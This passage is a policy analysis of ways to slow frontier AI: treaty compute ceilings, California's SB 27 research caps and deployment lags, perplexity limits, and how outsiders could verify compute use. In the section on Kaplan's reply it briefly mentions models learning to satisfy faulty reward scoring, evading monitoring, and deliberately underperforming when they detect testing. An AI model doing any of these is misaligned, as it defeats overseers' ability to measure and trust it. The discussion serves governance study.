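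Access to chips is the main incentive to join. Under the draft, only members could own large AI clusters or count on buying new chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested a similar bargain for a less restrictive system, in which countries without certified AI regulation could not import advanced chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips can each be carried out by only one to three companies, while each product that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. This gives members considerable power over most countries, but less over China, which is developing its own chip industry. That is a good reason to make China a founding member.

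Members could put sanctions on a country that still tried to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. They would agree in advance not to treat this as aggression. The country under attack would have made no such promise, and if it had nuclear weapons it might retaliate. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would consider an attack anyway once they understood the danger, and that written rules would make attacks easier to predict and limit. That may be true, but a misjudgement about a data centre could then start a war.

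The United States and China would also have to prefer halting to racing. A run at MIRI's ceiling costs only about $1 million, so having more chips would no longer give a country much advantage in training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead. A government would refuse if it expected to win the race and control the result, but it would have much less to lose by agreeing if it thought nobody could control superintelligence.

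They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same thresholds and describes a gradual path. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, later notify each other before major training runs, and only then negotiate limits that both could verify.

### What people would give up

People would lose less under a ceiling than under a ban on AI, because they could keep using existing models. Many specialised systems would also fit below the ceiling. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, according to Aguirre, so MIRI's rules would not require approval for it. The largest biological model in Epoch AI's 2024 survey, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, would need approval but would be below the ceiling.

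The main loss from a ceiling would be better general models and whatever people could have done with them. Aguirre accepts that some medical advances would come later and calls this "a real cost", but argues that people can still build advanced AI after a delay, while a disaster may be irreversible. However, patients who die during the delay could not benefit from those advances later.

The case for a halt depends mainly on how likely AI is to cause a disaster. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify one. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about something that has never happened. Someone who thought the chance was one in 100,000 could reasonably conclude that a halt would sacrifice too much.

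### How many years could a ceiling buy?

Let D be the compute that a dangerous model would take with the methods available when the ceiling begins. If everyone obeys the ceiling C, and D is larger than C, a legal run can produce that model after

log(D/C) / log g

years. Without a ceiling, the largest runs would grow as well. If they started at R and kept growing fivefold a year, somebody could reach the same capability after

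log(D/R) / log(5g)

years. Suppose that D is 10²⁸ FLOP and the largest run so far took 10²⁷. The table shows how long it would take to reach the dangerous level at three rates of algorithmic progress.

| Rule | g = 1.3, research mostly stopped | g = 3 | g = 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP | 8.8 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| Ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP | 26 years | 6.3 years | 3.5 years |
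| Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP | 35 years | 8.4 years | 4.7 years |

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year (g = 3), MIRI's ceiling would hold back dangerous AI for about seven and a half years and Aguirre's for a little over one. Lowering a ceiling tenfold adds 2.1 years at that rate. Slowing algorithmic progress to 30% a year does much more: a ceiling that would have lasted 8.4 years would last 35. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, which their ceiling is unlikely to provide unless the research ban works.

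D matters just as much, and nobody knows its value. If a dangerous model would take only 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, MIRI's ceiling would hold for 4.2 years at g = 3, and Aguirre's would already be too high. If 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, neither ceiling would delay it.

The calculation also assumes that existing models are safe to keep running, that no country outside the agreement has enough chips for a large run, and that nobody trains in secret. Secret training may be the hardest to rule out. Scher and colleagues think clusters of fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. Under their assumptions about speed, 100 H100s could reach MIRI's ceiling in four months, and pass it if they kept running.

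A single discovery could also shorten the delay. With g otherwise at 3, another advance as large as the transformer would shorten it by 1.8 years. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with a race, but might not be long enough to learn how to control superintelligence.

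## Would limits on research compute or on measured capability work better?

A fixed ceiling on training runs becomes less effective as researchers find better methods, and most of the experiments behind those methods are far smaller than any proposed ceiling. In 2026, many people who wanted to slow AI down turned their attention from the size of single runs to the research behind better methods.

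AI models had also begun to do part of that research. If a company's models help to build better ones, each generation can speed up the next. At the end of July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. A week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested rules that the government could impose on American companies without an international agreement. They write for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts advanced AI and proposes policies for it. One option would make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for building better models.

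By the end of November, two companies had slowed some of their own work. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

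### What SB 27 would require

California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would turn such promises into law. Its two main limits are a cap on the share of a company's compute that may go to frontier AI research and a deployment lag before the company may use a new model in that research.

| Provision | Start | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute cap | 1 April 2027 | The percentage |
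| Deployment lag | 1 April 2027 | The length of the wait |
| Further limits by the state's Office of Emergency Services | July 2027 | Whether the office uses the power, and how |
| Independent checks on companies' compute reports | 1 October 2028 | Nothing major |

The limits would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months. That sum includes staff pay as well as compute, but only for research on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets five companies.

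Covered companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, what their models can do, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work. The Office of Emergency Services could tighten the limits or require a minimum share of compute for safety. The office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Mowshowitz reads the bill as also allowing limits on how fast and how far capabilities may advance.

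The Attorney General could seek fines of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for each day of each violation. That percentage is also blank. Whether the fines matter will depend on it, because $1 million a day for a year is less than 1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion.

### A company held to 30%

Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100 chips and uses 60% of them for frontier research. Capping research's share at 30% would cut its research chips from 600,000 to 300,000. But if the company's total grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity has done recently, its research compute will exceed the level before the cap within a year.

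| | Total chips | Research chips without a cap | Research chips under a 30% cap | Cap that would hold research at 300,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 million | 600,000 | 300,000 | 30% |
| After one year | 2.6 million | 1.56 million | 780,000 | 11.5% |
| After two years | 6.8 million | 4.1 million | 2.0 million | 4.4% |

If the share falls from s₀ to s₁ and the total grows by a factor of G each year, research compute is back at its old level after

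log(s₀/s₁) / log G

years. Here that is 0.73 years, or about nine months. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown a little over fourfold a year since 2023, and at that rate the cut would last less than six months. A fixed percentage therefore delays the growth of research compute once, by a constant amount, and leaves the rate of growth unchanged.

The company could also comply without giving up any research chips. If it bought another million chips and used them all for customers, its 600,000 research chips would be 30% of the total. The cap might help to pay for them, because chips moved from research to customers earn money. If idle chips count towards the total, a company could also lower its research share with chips that it hardly uses.

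At this rate of growth, the state would have to lower the cap by about a fifth every quarter just to keep research compute steady. The bill has a suitable mechanism, since the Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps quarterly, according to Focal News. But the office would have to justify each cut.

### Why add a deployment lag?

Under SB 27, the wait starts from the last change to a model's parameters, so any further training restarts it. During the wait, the company may train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. The company may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve its designs or training processes.

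The lag matters more as AI takes over more of the research. Suppose each generation of models does the research for the next. If that work takes 12 months, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most a quarter. If AI later cuts the work to one month, the same wait makes the cycle about four times as long. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait.

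A cap cuts research compute immediately, whether people or AI agents are doing the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a LessWrong post by two of the August proposal's writers, rates a cap as equally good as a deployment lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The post partly responds to Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who prefers blocking the internal use of new models to moving compute away from research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is very short compared with the nine months that Lifland and colleagues suggested in August.

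### The AI Futures Project's case, and its doubts

The AI Futures Project supports SB 27 mainly because it expects AI to automate AI research very soon. In their analysis of the bill, Lifland and colleagues report that one member's median forecast for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers is May 2027, and the others' medians are later that year. They think the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain a year. Researchers could use the time to make AI systems safer, and governments could use it to negotiate a more lasting slowdown.

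The size of the delay depends on the percentage that California chooses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI, by a year. By the formula above, that cut would set research compute back by 18 months. It makes sense that progress would slip by less, since a cap doesn't limit the number of human researchers or their ideas. If the delay were again two-thirds of the setback in research compute, a cut from 60% to 30% would cause a delay of about six months.

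Lifland and colleagues worry most about the bill's exemption for models below 10²⁵ FLOP, because a company could do its research with small new models instead of large ones. They think methods already improve fast enough for a small new model to beat the older, larger ones that a lag of several months would permit.

That depends on how fast methods improve inside the leading companies. At the 3.5-fold yearly gain that Mertens and colleagues measured across the field, a new model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP would match a nine-month-old model trained with about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For it to match one trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, methods would have to improve 16-fold a year. The exemption may do less damage at first than Lifland and colleagues fear, but the damage would grow every year. A company could also use the exemption to avoid being covered by the bill at all, since research on small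 models doesn't count towards the $1 billion threshold. Lifland and colleagues want California to remove or revise the exemption.

The bill is also loose about **measurement**, because it counts operations and lets each company choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses half of its identical chips for research and half for customers. If it could rate the customers' chips at their 8-bit peak speed, which is twice the 16-bit speed, and the research chips at the 16-bit speed, its reported research share would fall from 50% to 33%. Larsen and Dean would instead count chip-hours and convert every chip to a common unit.

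Any limit also needs a definition of research. Larsen and Dean would count all work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. For example, training a model to notice its own mistakes would probably count in full. This definition would take compute away from some useful safety research, but a narrower one would let companies relabel ordinary research as safety work.

Companies would be under the cap for 18 months before anyone independent had to check their figures, and the regulator couldn't audit them itself during that time. Lifland and colleagues also point out that a startup could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without waiting. If the results then reached the large developer, it would have got around both limits. Lifland and colleagues' other main fear is that the whole bill is too weak and will come too late.

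### Objections to slowing research at all

Some people object to the aim as well as the details. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a full pause would be a blunder, because a country that paused might later have to resume AI development from a worse position. He is more open to adjusting the speed of progress, but says that nobody has settled what this means and that many of the mechanisms for it are flawed. He still expects governments to try it, and wants people to work out the details before a crisis pushes lawmakers into a bad version.

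Competition with China is one way a country could end up worse off. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. A cap is milder than a pause, but the year's delay its supporters hope for is longer than that lead. Lifland and colleagues answer that Chinese companies would also slow down, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer American methods to steal. This would reduce the loss, but Chinese companies could still do their own research, so the gap could still narrow.

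It is also strange to limit research as a share of compute, because a company with more customers, and therefore more chips, could do more of the research that the law treats as dangerous. Under a 30% cap, a company with three million chips could use 900,000 for research, while a rival with one million could use 300,000. Companies that now use the largest share of their compute for research would have to make the largest cuts, so the cap would probably affect Anthropic more than OpenAI. A limit on the absolute amount of research compute would be the same for every company and wouldn't weaken as companies bought more chips. Mowshowitz reports that the pseudonymous AI commentator Roon, who likes other parts of SB 27, has doubts about limiting compute by fractions.

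Another objection is that slowing progress now could cause a jump later. A company could move its chips back to research all at once when a cap ended, or if it broke the cap. A deployment lag has a similar problem, because stronger models accumulate before release. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept this in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but reply that a delay is harmful on balance only if the later acceleration does more harm than the extra time did good. They also note that a government could lift the limits gradually.

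SB 27 would restrict the largest developers and leave smaller ones free to spend all their compute on research, so the common criticism that AI regulation protects large companies from competition is less convincing here. The better objection is that a cap could do harm if the danger is less urgent than supporters believe. It would slow useful research along with dangerous research, and a badly run agency could set it far too low. Mowshowitz says he would not have endorsed a bill like this a year earlier, because he would have worried too much that the state would apply it poorly or too aggressively. He now supports it because he thinks AI could start improving itself without much human help in less than a year. Someone who expects that to take ten years has little reason to accept the same risk.

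### Perplexity as a stopping point

A government could instead limit what models can do, if it had a good way to measure that. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to measure it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), on 22 November. Altman and Brockman took up the idea in an essay on 30 November.

Perplexity measures how well a pre-trained model predicts text. Suppose that a text has four tokens, and that the model gave the right ones probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. Multiplied together, these come to 1%. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities:

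perplexity = 1 / (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/4) = 3.2

The model's perplexity was 3.2, meaning that its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 3.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, here 1.15, which is the loss in scaling laws.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on private code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). At the rate of improvement that Cotra and Denain found for 2026,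 the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then agree on the next limit. The Rupture Brief points out that neither OpenAI essay names anyone outside the companies to check the results.

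A perplexity limit has an important advantage over a ceiling on training compute because it doesn't loosen as training becomes more efficient. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given loss, a FLOP ceiling allows a stronger model than before, while a perplexity limit stops the run sooner.

Companies can't compare their scores directly, because they use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. If a second model gave the same four-token text the same overall probability of 1% but split it into six tokens, its perplexity would be only 2.2. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models' perplexity look lower. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this fairly easily. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could make a shared test.

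### Kaplan's reply

Replying for Anthropic on 4 December, Jared Kaplan welcomed shared measures but gave three reasons not to rely on perplexity as a limit. The most basic is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, explains that a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. For example, a minimum legal loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but allowed o3, at 0.902.

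Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open reasoning models whose pre-training had reached the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If that also holds for the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. It may not hold, and companies that couldn't improve pre-training would put more effort into everything else.

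Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its model's perplexity worse without making the model much less capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one, such as an unusual mix of training data. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most other measures. It may be harder to manipulate than ordinary test scores, but companies have never had a legal reason to make their perplexity look bad.

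Finally, Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A model trained with rewards may learn to satisfy a faulty scoring system instead of doing what its developers want. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

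Besides perplexity, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but they are harder to measure, and a model that detected it was being tested might deliberately underperform. Kaplan suggests using them together with Amodei's waiting period, which would give evaluators time to examine a finished model.

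Limits on finished models leave companies free to collect better methods while they wait. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that another country could steal these unused methods, which would pressure companies to end the slowdown. He adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

### Choosing what to limit

| | Training compute of one run | Share of compute used for research | Perplexity |
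|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | How much computation went into a model | How much of its capacity a company uses to make AI more capable | How well a pre-trained model predicts text |
| What it misses | Better methods, and inference after release | Growth in total compute, and more efficient research | Reinforcement learning, tools and other later improvements |
| How to game it | Learn from a larger model, or leave some computation out of the count | Relabel research, choose favourable units, or move research to another company | Make the model worse at predicting the test text but not at useful work |
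| When it is known | Before training, from the plan | Continuously, if the company logs every job | Forecast before training, then measured during it |

A company can measure perplexity on saved copies of a model during pre-training and stop training when perplexity reaches the limit. The company learns the model's overall capability only after post-training, when it already has the model and someone could steal it.

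Of the three, a research cap would slow overall progress the most, because it applies to pre-training, reinforcement learning and the search for better methods. It would need to cover small models too, and the state would have to keep lowering it as companies bought more chips. But a cap sets no point at which development must stop, so a company that reached a dangerous capability while using only 15% of its compute for research would still be within the law.

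A perplexity limit could provide a stopping point for pre-training, but a company that reached it could move its research chips to reinforcement learning. A cap on research compute would leave it fewer chips to move. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit even on its own, but would much prefer it combined with restrictions on the search for better pre-training methods.

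## Can outsiders check that a compute limit is being kept?

Checking compliance with a compute limit requires knowing how much compute a developer used, and at present that figure comes from the developer. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari found that the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and the UK's voluntary scheme all lacked an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

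Erben and colleagues distinguish two things a regulator may want to do: check a figure that a developer has declared, and make sure that nobody carried out a large run without declaring it. To check a declared figure, an inspector starts with a known company and model, and can ask for records and see whether they are consistent. To rule out undeclared runs, somebody has to account for every large group of chips in the world.

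A small calculation shows how much the second task adds. Suppose that every chip on a register kept a trustworthy log, and that 1% of those chips had taken part in an undeclared run. The chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^n

Checking 500 logs would therefore give a 99% chance of finding the run, even if the register listed millions of chips. But sampling the register would reveal nothing about chips that aren't on it.

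### Checking a declared figure

The easiest check is to compare a developer's records with one another. Erben and colleagues want developers to notify the regulator when they commit chips to a run, usually between a few days and two weeks before training starts. By then a developer knows the model's design, the number of chips and roughly how efficiently they will run, so it can give the regulator a forecast of the run's compute to compare with the final total.

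After training, the regulator can estimate the compute used from the model's size and data, from chip-hours, and from electricity use, then compare the three estimates. A data centre draws roughly 1 kilowatt for each H100 chip, so DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, which took 2.664 million chip-hours on similar chips, should have used about 2.7 gigawatt-hours. If electricity records showed 27 gigawatt-hours, the regulator would have good reason to ask what else the chips had been used for. Erben and colleagues would treat estimates more than ten times apart as evidence that a developer had broken the rules.

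European regulators could already check a developer's reported compute against its reported training time and energy use, because the AI Act requires developers to document all three. Developers reveal some commercial secrets, but only to the regulator. All the numbers come from the developer, however, so comparing them will catch careless mistakes more easily than fraud.

Cloud companies can be a second source of figures. For billing, they already record how many chips a customer rented, how the chips were connected and for how long. These records give an upper limit on the size of a run, and Ansari rates them as ready to use. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by its pattern of chip and network use. It did so with 95% accuracy in one set of tests on ten model designs, but those tests assumed that customers weren't trying to hide anything.

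A government that collects these records learns a lot about what companies are working on, and privacy law may restrict sending them abroad. That restriction matters in Europe because about 75% of data centres are outside it. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer their cloud company's records as proof. The proof is weaker when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

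Regulators can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Such estimates are rough, but a declared figure far below the estimate would stand out. Outsiders could not tell, however, whether the developer had understated the total or used an unusually good training method.

Employees know whether their company is keeping to a compute limit. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues count whistleblowers among the few means that help with both declared and undeclared runs. Protecting whistleblowers requires no new technology or constant monitoring, but nobody can count on one coming forward.

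### Looking for undeclared runs

Cloud companies could verify the identity of anyone who rents a large amount of compute, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Ansari describes a proposal for them to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. Ansari expects such checks to be possible soon and sees coordination between cloud companies as the main difficulty. These checks don't cover developers that own their chips.

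For those, a regulator would need a register of chips and data centres. Some companies announce their purchases, as Meta did with 350,000 H100s, and a law could make chip sellers report large orders. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to show how much can be learned from public information. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them, but had identified the buildings housing only 15%. It was looking only for very large sites, so a determined government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the 4.5 million chips without an identified owner could be traced too, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

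New chips are much easier to track. Only ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, three companies make the memory those chips need, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the processors. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement began. That search would have to be thorough, because a fixed limit doesn't rise as chips improve, so old chips could be used to reach it for as long as they worked.

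Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten say this works reliably above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. In the analysis they rely on, a computer program found every site above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Smaller data centres are harder to identify because their cooling equipment is much like that of hospitals and hotels. Electricity records make data centres hard to distinguish even at 10 megawatts, since factories and cryptocurrency miners also use a lot of power around the clock.

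Whether satellites are good enough to check compliance depends on how high the limit is. The table shows how many H100s would need to run for a year at 35% utilisation to reach each limit.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power | Can satellites find a site of that size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 92,000 | 92 megawatts | Yes, usually |
| 10²⁶ | 9,200 | 9 megawatts | Borderline |
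| 10²⁵ | 920 | 0.9 megawatts | Rarely |
| 10²⁴ | 92 | 0.09 megawatts | No |

A lower ceiling holds back dangerous AI for longer but is harder to check. Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly easy to monitor from space, while MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ would require informants, sales records and tracking individual chips. Spreading training over many sites weakens every check that relies on finding large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figures assume nobody is trying to hide. They couldn't rule out a government hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site near the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

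### Finding out where a chip is

Smuggling has already pushed American lawmakers towards one chip-based check. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) says AI chips are indisputably reaching countries that aren't allowed to have them, including China, although nobody knows how many.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual proposal for checking where a chip is. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds puts the chip within ct/2 of the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. The exchange doesn't reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing, so the owner gives up little privacy. It also doesn't reveal whether a chip in a permitted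 location is being used for a forbidden run.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that the method works in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer cites research suggesting that the necessary software update might cost less than $1 million. CSET is more cautious, expecting a "feasible but non-trivial cost" for a whole system, and thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. The method would still help generate leads that inspectors could follow up in person. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

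In November the Senate was considering adding the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, to its annual defence bill. The industry's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, one of its members, had privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet them, according to an MIT Technology Review interview described in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

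### Sensors beside the chips

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they still have to find out what it is doing. This is especially hard for rival governments, because neither will trust a measuring device that the other built or controls. Several groups are therefore working on sensors that sit outside the chip.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip. Software learned what the current looked like during permitted work, then raised an alarm whenever it looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained undeclared training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The result depended on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. In two earlier tests in 2026, the software learned from examples of training instead. It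 recognised training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but was less accurate against some attempts to disguise it.

These are good results for a new method, but data centres are much larger than the experiment. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, and inspectors could look for many chips raising the alarm together. Still, somebody needs to test the method on a real cluster before a treaty relies on it.

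Measuring how much computation took place is harder than recognising its type. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements on A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computation a power reading would fail to rule out. In the worst case, the hidden computation could exceed the machine's entire capacity for the declared work. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to about 6% of capacity. A regulator could accept that margin for a threshold used as a filter, but it may be too large for a ceiling, because 6% of capacity at a site with 100,000 H100s comes to 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days.

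Another approach is to record all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes how to do this at the connection between a data centre and the outside world, which gives inspectors evidence to compare with the declared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a fuller design for countries such as the United States and China. It includes controls on what information reaches the other side, because the recordings would otherwise expose customers' data and companies' secrets.

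Nobody has yet shown that the full system works in a data centre. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists demonstrations and pilots among the next steps, beginning with a site that only runs finished models. The design doesn't help with data centres that inspectors don't know about. In the discussion of the draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, its author calls this "a very important, upstream problem" whose solutions are more political than technical.

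### Checks built into chips

A chip that could measure its own computation and prove the measurement correct would resolve many of these questions. Ansari's April 2026 review rates how close such features are to being ready.

| Feature | What it would let an outsider confirm or do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Signed report on the chip's software | That the chip is running approved software | Near-term for commercial use, needs research for treaties |
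| Secure area that vouches for a job | That a run stayed below a limit, without showing the model | Needs research |
| Operation meter | How many FLOP a chip has performed | Needs research |
| Proof of training | That a model came from the declared run | Needs research |
| Licence that expires | Slow or stop a chip whose owner breaks the rules | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several governments | Stop a run from starting without everyone's consent | Speculative |

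Some of the hardware needed to check a compute limit already exists. H100s count their own operations, but Nvidia built the counters for finding faults, and they aren't secure enough to settle a dispute between governments. The chips also have a secure area that can be used to confirm which software is running in it. When Ansari wrote, this check didn't yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and a large training run uses thousands. One design for a licensing circuit would take up less than 1% of an H100, so space on the chip is a smaller obstacle than the time needed to develop and test the circuit.

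Proof of training would work by saving copies of the model during the run. Inspectors could then repeat short stretches of the run and check whether the result matches the next copy. They would need the model and its data to do this, so one proposal would have both sides agree on a neutral cluster for running the checks. Ansari found no method that was both provably secure and practical for the largest runs.

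Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. Work that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then, better training methods would have weakened any fixed limit set today. Requiring such features is possible because there are few chip factories, but Ansari expects this to remain true only until between 2032 and 2036.

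The political problems may be harder to solve than the engineering ones. A meter reveals fairly little, but whoever controls an expiring licence can shut down another country's data centres by not renewing it. Countries that import their chips have good reason to refuse such licences, and Ansari thinks engineering cannot remove this objection. Sharing control among several governments might help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

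### Filters at home and ceilings between rivals

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare checks on compute to tax audits, and the comparison explains why a filter threshold can rely on self-reporting. Most people fill in their own tax returns, and the system works because the tax office can demand records and punish fraud. A developer has a reason to report honestly if

q × F > s

where q is the chance that somebody discovers a false report, F is the fine and s is what the developer would save. A company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion risks up to €1.2 billion under the EU's AI Act. If a false report saved it €20 million, a 2% chance of discovery would be enough. A small developer faces a maximum of €15 million, so it would take a 20% chance to outweigh a saving of €3 million.

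A regulator can also correct a filter's mistakes. If a developer understates its compute by half, the regulator may overlook a model at first but can add it when test scores or an employee's report reveal the error. California's SB 53 works on this basis, as the title of *Trust but Verify* suggests. A cap on research compute needs closer checking, because nobody can tell from a finished model how a company divided its chips between research and other uses. SB 27 would eventually require independent verification.

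The same reasoning does not hold between rival states. No court can fine the United States or China, and a government that expected a secret training run to give it a decisive lead would accept almost any penalty. It could also order its companies to lie and its cloud providers to confirm the lie. If the limit is meant to prevent a disaster, discovering a violation afterwards may be too late. Even two governments that intended to comply would need proof of each other's compliance, since each would otherwise be tempted to cheat for fear that the other already had.

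Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can agree on inspections, and Ansari rates visits to data centres as possible today. But inspectors can't detect chips at a border the way they can detect radioactive material, and a model's parameters, unlike uranium, can be copied by a thief. Visits also take a lot of labour and show only what is happening at the time. The MIRI agreement would therefore keep large clusters in monitored facilities, where inspectors have continuing access.

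Inspectors at such a facility can start work before sensors are perfect. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, they can have chips switched off when they can't tell what the chips are doing, and confirming that a chip is off is much easier than identifying its work. Better sensors would mainly allow more of those chips to stay on, which would make an agreement cheaper to keep and governments more willing to sign it.
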